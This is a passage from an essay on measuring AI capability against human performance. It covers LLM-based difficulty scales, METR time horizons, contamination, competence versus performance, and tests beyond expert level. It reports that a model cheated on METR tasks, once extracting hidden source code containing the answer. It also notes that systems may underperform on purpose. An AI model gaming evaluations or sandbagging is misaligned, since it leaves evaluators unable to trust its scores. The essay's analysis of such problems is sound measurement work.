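| Correlation with the true rates, with an LLM | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with no adjustment | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, every LLM had a smaller average error than the unadjusted figures, and the best one cut it by more than half, although two LLMs had slightly lower correlations. On TIMSS, compared with the unadjusted figures, two of the five LLMs had slightly smaller errors and three had larger ones. All five had lower correlations, so someone who assumed that every country did as well as the one whose results they had would have ordered the questions better than the LLMs did.

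The comparison of correlations may be a little unfair, because the 0.83 averages separate results for each country, while the figures for the LLMs seem to pool all the countries. But Romero and colleagues also report average correlations for two clusters of countries. The average was about 0.59 in a cluster that includes the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in one that includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Both are well below 0.83, so the adjustment still seems to have done harm.

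They attribute the split to cultural distance from the LLMs' training data, and argue that this shows the method fails predictably rather than at random. That may be right, but the scale is supposed to represent all the world's people, and most of them live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

The test was also easier than the real task. The subgroup was part of the whole group, and in the main ICAR sample, for example, 66% of participants were women, so their results largely determined the overall rate. Going from a sample of students to everyone alive is a much larger extrapolation, and the LLMs' estimates for it differed. On ICAR, the average distance between an LLM's estimate for the world and the sample's actual success rate seems to have been 17 points for one LLM and 34 for another, so the two LLMs' estimates must have differed by at least 17 points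 on average. On UK Biobank, the gap between the LLMs with the most and least cautious estimates was at least 23 points.

#### What a 3-point error does to a logarithmic scale

Even the small errors on ICAR are too large for measuring rare abilities. The next table uses a base of 10 and shows where questions fall on the scale if the estimated share is 3 points too high or too low.

| True share who succeed | True level | Level if the estimate is 3 points too high | Level if it is 3 points too low |
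|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| 1% | 2.00 | 1.40 | None, since the share would be negative |
| 0.1% | 3.00 | 1.51 | None |

If an LLM's estimate of the share of people who can answer a question is 3 percentage points too high, a question that one person in a hundred can answer looks almost the same as one that one in a thousand can. Errors may be smaller than average on such questions, since there is less room to be wrong when almost everyone fails. But to place a question within 0.1 of level 2, an LLM would have to estimate the 1% success rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

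Near the middle of the human range, an error of 3 percentage points hardly matters, but an error of 12 points, as on TIMSS, does. Suppose half of the world would fail a question, but an LLM estimates that 62% would. Someone who can only just answer it is average but would appear to be 0.3 standard deviations above average. Using many questions reduces such errors if they are random, but not if the LLM consistently overestimates how many people would fail.

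#### Levels of different sizes

The original scales use a base of 10 for every ability, which is a problem because the bases estimated in the calibration range from about 1 to about 32.

| Ability | Base | Share of the variation that the fitted line explains |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long a competent person needs) | 32 | 65% |
| Attention | 17 | 86% |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 64% |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 77% |
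| Comprehension | 1.6 | 43% |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 67% |

Each further level divides the share of people who succeed by a number called the base. If the base were 1, the same share would succeed at every level. Going up two levels divides the share by about 1,000 for volume but only by 2.6 for comprehension. A system that reaches level 4 in comprehension may therefore be less unusual by human standards than one that reaches level 2 in volume, although comparing the raw levels would suggest the opposite.

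The exact bases are less certain, because each line is fitted to at most five averages, which come from the LLMs' estimates. For social cognition, the line slopes the wrong way, as if harder questions were easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples at the higher levels.

They also respond to the objection that measuring AI against people is circular when AI helped to build the scale. They say we could take the average human foot as a unit of length and then use it to measure people's feet. This is a good defence of using people as the unit, but it doesn't show that the scale is accurate. An LLM that misjudges what people find hard could distort the scale that testers then use to measure that same LLM.

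### METR's time horizon

METR uses a simpler human-anchored scale, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours (METR, 2026). Most of the 228 are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

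METR estimates the horizon as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program usually marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits the curve

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

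where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is the slope.

This is an item response model with log *h* as ability and log *t* as difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by how long people take rather than by the pattern of successes, and it gives each model, rather than each task, its own slope. The formula cannot represent item bias, because it treats any two tasks that take people equally long as equally hard for any given model.

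The time a task takes people is "a very imperfect proxy" for its difficulty to models, as METR acknowledges. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if the proxy were accurate, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task that takes people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Instead, it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

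#### What a horizon says about human level

The hours in an eight-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do whatever a professional does in a working day. METR's human testers have about five years' experience on average, and most attended leading universities, but they come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

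The scale also depends on the people whose times define it. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, METR let its human testers use language models on some tasks, which shortens the human times and therefore the models' horizons. If such help halved every human time, every model's horizon would also halve, with no change in the models.

The biggest obstacle to reading human level off this scale is that METR's page lists horizons for models but not for people. People may not succeed at every task on the list. Suppose that ten experts try a task and four complete it, in 5, 7, 9 and 12 hours. METR would record the geometric mean of the four successful times, 7.8 hours, as the task's length. A model that succeeds in half its attempts has done better than the experts, 60% of whom failed, but many readers would take its 50% success rate to mean that it is only half as good as people.

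METR acknowledges that its statistical model leaves out people's failures. The median in ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem, because it included only players who had finished the level. No point on METR's scale will mark the human level until someone measures a human horizon. METR could do this by counting people's failures and fitting the same curve to people as to machines, with the same time limits and similar incentives for everyone.

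#### How finely it can measure

To decide whether two horizons are close, we need to know what counts as a small difference. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller gain in capability than going from eight to sixteen. The spread among people is at least a meaningful unit. METR found that 80% of successful human attempts take between about a third of the task's typical time and three times that time, and it models this variation with a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of the time. Someone 0.3 standard deviations faster than average would therefore complete tasks about 26% longer in the same time. Some of this variation must be luck, so lasting differences between people are probably smaller than these figures suggest.

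METR's time-horizon estimates for the strongest models are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns that capability levels are really hard to tell apart in this range. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so the two intervals can't show which model is better, although a paired comparison on the same tasks might. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

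The result also depends on the analysis. METR tried several reasonable alternatives for Opus 4.6, along with one deliberate change to its results.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
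| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is the strangest because it gives the model better results than it had, yet lowers its horizon by three hours. The few failures on very short tasks make the standard curve shallow. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6, so its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes even though its 50% horizon is 12 hours. When the curve is this shallow, models with very different horizons have similar success rates. On 12-hour tasks, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 50% of the time and one with a 9-hour horizon 46% of the time. Detecting that difference using only 12-hour tasks would take about 2,100 tasks per model.

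When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This made its time horizon more uncertain, because the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 8-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. The horizons in the table assume a slope of 0.6 and use only these ten results.

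| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | about 4 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 57% | about 13 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | about 33 hours |

Counting cheating as failure seems right if we want to know what a model achieves under the rules. But a model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so that score may understate its ability. To compare models with people fairly, we would also need to know how often people would cheat given the same opportunity.

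#### Longer tasks and real work

METR has since moved beyond its original set of tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

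Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Longer tasks should help METR measure strong models more precisely, but these results suggest that the time a person needs for an open-ended task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

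Data from OpenAI also suggest that AI's horizon is shorter on real research tasks than METR's estimates imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Putting these two figures into METR's formula gives a horizon of a little over two hours, whereas METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart dramatically overestimate how long a real research task AI can handle.

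He is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary research, but the two figures don't contradict each other. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real research is messier. The people also differ. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the company's code and past experiments, a task that takes them four hours might take METR's newcomers much longer, and would then count as longer on METR's scale.

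Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A single horizon for "research" would depend on how much of each kind of work the testers included.

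## What equal scores show about ability

Suppose testers overcome all these problems of measurement. A machine and a typical adult take a long test, and an equivalence test shows that their scores differ by less than a narrow margin. Anyone who concludes that the two are equally intelligent still relies on three premises:

1. Equal scores on a fair sample of tasks mean equal success on all tasks of that kind.
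2. The sample covers what we mean by intelligence.
3. Intelligence consists in success at such tasks.

The conclusion follows if all three are true, but critics have attacked each of them.

### Questions the machine has seen before

A sample of questions is not fair if one side already knows the answers. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, which can include published tests and their answer keys, a problem researchers call contamination. A memorised answer earns a mark but does not show that the model could answer another question of the same kind.

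If a system could answer a share *a* of the questions unaided and has memorised a share *m* of the answers, its expected score is

*a* + *m*(1 − *a*)

Suppose a system could answer 70% of a test's questions without memorisation, and has also memorised a tenth of the answers. If it is equally likely to have memorised easy and hard questions, it scores 73%. The extra 3 points would hardly matter in a comparison between a beginner and an expert. But they would lift a system from the human average to slightly above it if people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

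Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If a model gets 80% of the old questions right and 60% of the new ones, the formula implies that it had memorised half of the old answers. Smaller amounts of memorising are harder to detect. Detecting a drop from 73% to 70% takes about 3,500 old and 3,500 new questions, and with 500 of each, testers can reliably detect only drops of at least about 8 points. A contamination check that finds nothing may therefore miss enough memorising to change the verdict on a system near human level. Using only unpublished questions is safer.

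New questions do not help if they share a flaw with the old ones. Ernest Davis's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* gives the example of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which programs had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Workers were paid to write second sentences of each kind, and they often produced a contradiction just by adding a negation. Researchers later found that a program could classify the pairs fairly accurately from the second sentence alone. Such a program would do equally well on new pairs by the same workers.

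### Performance and competence

Equal scores can also mislead if the conditions suit one side better. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) addresses this with a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Apparently they expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands.

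Firestone draws three rules for fair comparisons from experiments with image-recognition programs:

1. **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a program call it a dog, while people see no change at all. When researchers required the changes to work through a simulated human retina, the altered cat looked like a dog to people too, if they saw it only briefly.
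2. **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would explain.
3. **Adapt the task to each side.** People recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a critical size, and then suddenly fail. Programs declined gradually on the same pieces. When researchers instead used pieces chosen to suit the programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

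Firestone is mainly interested in whether people and machines process information in similar ways, not whether they are equally able. The third rule makes it harder to compare levels of ability, because scores are no longer directly comparable when the two sides do different tasks. The first rule can also remove a real advantage. Firestone mentions game-playing programs that see the whole map at once and react faster than any person could. Testers should remove those advantages if they want to compare strategy, but not if they want to know who would win.

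Researchers have since found similar problems with language models. Hu and Frank (2024) showed that the extra demands of a task can hide what a model is able to do. Hu and Levy (2023) found that asking a model a question is not equivalent to measuring the probabilities it gives to different words. For example, a model might give the grammatical version of a sentence a higher probability but still answer wrongly when asked which version is grammatical. Lampinen (2024) showed that comparisons between people and models depend heavily on how closely their test conditions match. If people receive instructions and practice questions and a model receives neither, the difference in scores partly measures the effect of that preparation.

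Testers can also be unfair to machines by overestimating people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes this bias, "anthropofabulation", as scoring a machine or animal against an inflated idea of human competence. In Ying and colleagues' study, participants agreed with the answer keys only about 70% of the time, which shows how large the inflation can be.

#### Why success shows more than failure

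If a system solves many new problems under fair conditions, it must have some ability to solve them. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the conditions may have stopped it from using the ability. A system may also score below its ability on purpose, in which case its score is only a lower limit on what it can do.

It is therefore easier to show that a machine is at least at human level than that it is exactly at human level. If it scores the same as the median adult, that is good evidence that it is not much worse. But a better prompt might raise its score, as a different harness raised Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, and better pay or more practice might raise the human score. Either could therefore be more able, even though their scores are equal.

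Failing a test is stronger evidence of inability once testers have removed other likely causes of failure. Chimpanzees who grow up around people do not learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much stronger evidence that chimpanzees cannot learn a human language than their failure to speak.

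Firestone describes a similar case with machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks on pictures of abstract shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but they were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Limits of human eyesight could not explain the gap, because people did better, and the answer format could not explain it either, because people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that the difference was deep. His conclusion applies to networks of that design and time, so a network that later learned the task would not contradict it.

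For a system close to human level, testers would have to keep improving the test conditions for both the system and the humans until neither score rose. They could never be certain that they had tried everything, but if several teams had tried and failed to raise a score, a large hidden ability would become less likely. A hidden ability of 0.3 standard deviations could still easily remain.

### What human tests leave out

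Even under perfect conditions, a test may cover too little. Davis points out that people write tests for other people, either to tell them apart or to decide who is fit for a task. The designers take for granted whatever all test-takers can do.

In an item response model, a question that 99% of people can answer gives only about a twenty-fifth as much information about them as one that half can answer, so test designers drop it. The resulting test is efficient for people but omits most of the abilities they share.

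Davis contrasts a school science exam question about how the particles in a block of iron change when it melts with a question no exam would include, "Is it possible to fold a watermelon?" A program that had learned to pass science exams might be able to answer the first but not the second. Human tests also rarely give credit for saying "I don't know", although recognising the limits of one's knowledge matters a great deal at work.

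Suppose half the tasks in a job are hard and half are easy. The average person gets 50% of the hard tasks right, and everyone gets all the easy ones right. A machine gets 50% of the hard tasks right and 80% of the easy ones. On a test of only the hard tasks, the machine and the average person score the same, but on the whole job the person gets 75% right and the machine 65%.

Davis's examples come from GPT-3 and other programs from around 2020, and current models would presumably have no trouble with the watermelon example. His argument about how people design tests does not depend on those examples. Testers can add easy questions, and ARC-AGI-3 partly does this by using games that people can learn without special knowledge. But nobody has a complete list of the abilities people share, and we may notice one only when a machine lacks it.

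Davis also warns about rare but disastrous errors. If a system makes an absurd mistake on one task in a thousand, a test of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. Even if the test caught the mistake, the average score would hardly change, although an employer might care about the mistake more than about any other result.

### Tests for any kind of mind

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem of coverage by defining intelligence without reference to people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in the 2000s. They describe a task as an environment in which an agent observes what happens, acts and receives rewards. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected performance, added up over every environment that a computer could simulate:

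*Υ* = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. As in the recursive Turing tests, each extra bit halves the weight.

The sum gives most of its weight to very simple environments, even though it leaves nothing out and so seems to satisfy the premise about coverage completely. In a toy version with one environment at each level of complexity from 1 upwards, all the levels above 10 together have a weight of 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. An agent that did perfectly up to level 10 and failed at everything harder would score 99.9% of the maximum. When we judge people, we normally pay more attention to how they deal with complicated problems.

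Nobody can calculate the measure either, because it includes infinitely many environments and no program can work out *K* for all of them. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes a practical substitute, the anytime test. It uses a finite sample of environments and an approximation to *K*, accounts for speed, and adjusts the complexity to suit the test-taker. Testers can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer they continue.

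#### The experiment of 2011

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of this test to people and to a machine. Speed did not count, and the complexity did not adapt. The player moved between cells on a screen, as did two computer-controlled characters, Good and Evil. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. Both repeated the same sequence of moves from different starting points. The player could see everything but had to work out which character was which and how they moved. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random would average zero.

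The 20 human participants were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Each did seven exercises, which had 3 to 9 cells and allowed 20 to 80 moves. The symbols on the screen had no obvious meaning, so Evil did not look dangerous.

The machine used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. It did the same exercises as the people. The researchers had first tried 400 combinations of its two main settings and kept the best.

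| | Q-learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.44 | −0.26 |

The difference of 0.022 was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.51), but the experiment was too small to show that the two sides were equal by the stricter standard of an equivalence test. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.09, or −0.3 to +0.6 standard deviations of the people's scores. Yet nobody thinks Q-learning is anywhere near that close to an educated adult in intelligence.

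Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not think so either. They wrote that "we do not consider Q-learning very intelligent" and concluded that their test probably was not general enough. They considered other explanations, such as the small number of exercises and the tuning of the program. People also remembered earlier exercises, while the program started afresh each time. But they thought the main problem was the choice of environments. Very simple patterns were the most likely to come up, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player, which prevented rich interaction. They wanted future tests to give more weight to building on earlier knowledge and dealing with others.

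The researchers estimated complexity from how far a computer could compress Good's sequence of moves, without using any human results. Both people and the program earned less when complexity was higher. A mathematical definition of difficulty can therefore help predict how both perform, though here it explained only about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% in the program's.

They could see that the test's result was wrong because they already knew that Q-learning was far less intelligent than people. If a test put a modern AI system level with the median adult, we would have no such knowledge to check the result against. A test can pass every check on clear cases and still cover intelligence too poorly to distinguish between near-equals.

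### The machine that looks everything up

The last premise is that intelligence consists in success at tasks. Maudlin's example of a look-up table that could respond correctly to anything a person typed is a version of a famous argument against this premise. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. A machine stores these conversations. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that matches everything so far and does the same.

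The machine would pass any one-hour test of conversation, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He claims only that some ways of producing good answers, such as looking them all up, do not count as intelligence. He does not require a machine to work like a human brain, and he would call Martians intelligent if they wrote good films and scientific papers, even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

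#### Is the table too big?

The obvious reply is that no such machine could exist. Block considers a rough estimate in which 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the programmers store only one reply to each remark, only the interrogator's 50 sentences can vary, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. Even six remarks from the interrogator would produce 10⁹⁰ possibilities, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

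Shieber accepts in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a memorising machine is logically possible, so a pass cannot strictly prove intelligence. He argues that a pass can still be overwhelming statistical evidence of it, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist. He strengthened the argument in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by including the time signals need to travel, since answers from a huge store would take too long to arrive. He wrote in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a memorising machine could pass only a test lasting a few seconds at most.

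Block had already answered the objection about size. He argued that if someone *defines* intelligence as the capacity to answer sensibly, a logically possible counterexample refutes the definition, just as a definition of life fails if it implies that paper clips are alive. He added that anyone who excludes the table because of its size is already appealing to how the machine works inside, which is what he says intelligence depends on.

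Block and Shieber both seem to be right, because they answer different questions. Block shows that intelligence cannot be defined as giving good answers. Shieber shows that, in our universe, a long run of good answers to freely chosen questions rules out a complete table. Testers need only Shieber's conclusion, since they are looking for evidence and not a definition.

#### Would new tasks expose it?

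A second reply is that the machine would fail at anything new. Block says the machine could handle questions about recent news by playing an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. The interrogator might instead invent a game, explain the rules and ask for a move. This would not expose the machine either, because its table already includes every conversation that fits into an hour, including those in which someone explains that game.

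New tasks expose any lookup table that could really exist, because it can hold only a tiny share of the possible conversations. A fixed test may not. An hour of conversation needs 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, but a published test of 500 questions needs only 500, and a model trained on that test may have memorised many of them. Block also suggested a more practical hybrid, combining a limited number of stored conversations with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA.

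#### Does the argument affect small differences?

Block's argument does not directly bear on whether a system is slightly above or slightly below human level. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, and states that he does not mean the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. A machine that lacks thought or reason is therefore outside the comparison with the median adult, however well it scores. The argument gives no grounds for rating a machine higher or lower if it does have them.

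One of his examples does show how borrowed intelligence can distort a measured level. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones either wins one game and loses the other or draws both, so he always scores 50% and earns a rating midway between theirs, even if he can barely play. Testers could discover this by giving him one opponent at a time.

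### Evidence that strengthens the inference

Testers who cannot look inside a system can still collect more evidence than a single score. The most useful evidence is behaviour that is hard to produce by memorising answers or specialising in a narrow range of tasks.

New tasks are the simplest of these. They work best when people who did not work on the old test, and so do not share its writers' habits, write them after the system's training has ended. If a machine and a group of people scored the same on the old tasks and still score the same on several independently written sets, a shortcut or a leaked answer key becomes an unlikely explanation.

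Testers can also alter old questions in ways that should not matter. Davis reports that an accidental space at the end of a line made GPT-3 fail a question it would otherwise have got right. He also says that a strong human Go player would still play well on a board of 20 by 20 lines instead of the usual 19 by 19, while a champion program could not represent the board.

People should take the altered test as well, because the changes may have made it harder for everyone. Suppose people and a machine both score 75% on the original questions. If both score 68% on the altered ones, the new version is harder. If people score 73% and the machine 60%, the original tie depended on details of the questions. This comparison uses four scores instead of two, so its standard error is √2 times as large if the scores have independent errors of the same size.

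#### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how success rises with practice. In the following invented example, a person and two machines end with the same score on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

| Practice puzzles | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% | 21% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

All three would score the same on a test given after 10,000 puzzles. Machine A probably knew this kind of puzzle already, so its results are weak evidence of how well it learns. Machine B learns, but it needs about a hundred times as much practice as the person. LeCun's remark that teenagers can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice is about this kind of difference.

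The curves show whether a tie is likely to last when the task changes. The person's skill at one puzzle is a reasonable guide to how quickly they would learn the next, whereas Machine B might need another 10,000 examples. The curves do not show which of the three is most intelligent, because that depends on how we weigh learning against knowledge.

#### Patterns of error

Two test-takers with the same score may fail on the same questions or on quite different ones. If their errors are unrelated and their success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong should be

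*c* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

With 70% each, this is 58%. Testers can compare the observed share, *o*, with this expected share by calculating

*κ* = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The result is 1 if the two succeed and fail on exactly the same questions, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. The next table shows two ways for a person and a machine to score 70% each on 100 questions.

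| | Similar errors | Different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 45 |
| Only the person right | 5 | 25 |
| Only the machine right | 5 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 5 |
| *κ* | 0.76 | −0.19 |

If the test's designers had happened to leave out every question that only the machine got right, the person would lead by 74% to 68% when the two make similar errors, and by 93% to 60% when they make different ones. A tie is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of questions when the test-takers make similar errors.

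A machine can be as capable as people without making similar errors, because it could solve as many problems by different methods. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also match their mistakes and doubts. Similar errors are also weaker evidence of equal ability if the machine learned them from human writing, since it may be repeating common mistakes without sharing the abilities that usually go with them.

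People also make different mistakes from one another, so requiring a *κ* of 1 from a machine would be too strict. Testers should first measure *κ* between two people of equal ability on the same questions, then check whether *κ* between the machine and a person is as high.

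## Measuring beyond the best human scores

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, 666 school students attempted six difficult problems. Seven of them earned perfect scores, and two companies claimed the same for their AI systems. A perfect score shows that a system matched the best contestants on these problems, but it sets no upper limit on the system's ability. Either system could be slightly better than those seven students or better than any living mathematician.

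Testers can write harder questions, but eventually they run out of questions that people can answer. After that they need tests that work even if nobody knows the answers.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A perfect score does not mean that a system never makes mistakes. If it gets a share *e* of all questions of some kind wrong, its chance of making no errors on *n* of them is (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. The highest error rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is

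*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Questions, all answered correctly | True error rate may be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The short formula is inaccurate for only six questions (it gives 50%), but even by the exact calculation, a system that solved all six olympiad problems might fail on more than a third of similar ones. A system that can solve 90% of such problems would get a perfect score about half the time.

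Systems with very different abilities can also both get perfect or near-perfect scores. On a test of 100 questions, a system with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and one with a 0.1% error rate has a 90% chance. In an item response model where *a* is 1, the two systems are 2.3 units apart, about as far as the median person is from the 99th percentile. Telling them apart reliably would require giving each system roughly 1,000 questions.

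### Answer keys and graders

Mistakes in an answer key matter more as systems improve. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of its FrontierMath problems and removed 12, according to Digital Applied (2026). Models' scores rose, which suggests that the models had been losing marks for correct answers.

If the answer key is wrong for five questions out of 100, a system that never errs scores 95%. A system that errs on 1% of questions scores about 94%, and most of the marks it loses are due to errors in the key. The person who wrote the key would score 100%, so a test-taker more able than that person can get a lower score, as in the Turing test.

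Expert graders can replace an answer key, but only if they can recognise work better than their own. A grader who notices the same flaws as a good professional will give full marks both to work slightly above that level and to work far above it. The grader may even mark the better work down for being hard to follow.

This problem is less serious in mathematics, because many mathematicians can check a proof that they could not have found. In the second round of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems questions from mathematicians' recent research, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. The referees also judged novelty and exposition. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such verdicts are subjective and that the refereeing has to be repeated for every new system.

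Graders of AI research disagree even about work by people. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Graders who disagree this much about ordinary papers are unlikely to agree on which of two exceptional ones is better.

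### Unsolved problems

An unsolved problem has no known answer for a system to memorise, and solving one goes beyond what anyone has done before. Adamczewski and Bloom built their test from 68 conjectures by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, chose those he thought most interesting and difficult among the 652 still open in August 2026.

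A system has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

By the same rule as for perfect scores, a model that solves none of 68 problems may have a true success rate of up to about 4%, above Astra's 3%. If two equally able models had solved two problems between them, one of them would have solved both about half the time. But Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts by Astra, some with larger budgets.

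| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's success on problems 74 and 126 was clearly not luck. The table also shows how much the score depends on the budget. Astra disproved problem 1 during the main run, but the result did not count because it cost $405.

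#### Neglected or hard?

A problem may be unsolved because it is very hard or because few people have tried it. If *n* equally good mathematicians have tried independently and failed, the next one's chance of success could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper confidence limit). After 300 failures this limit is about 1%, but after three it is 63%, calculated exactly because 3/*n* is inaccurate for small *n*. Solving a problem that only three people have tried is therefore weak evidence of superhuman ability.

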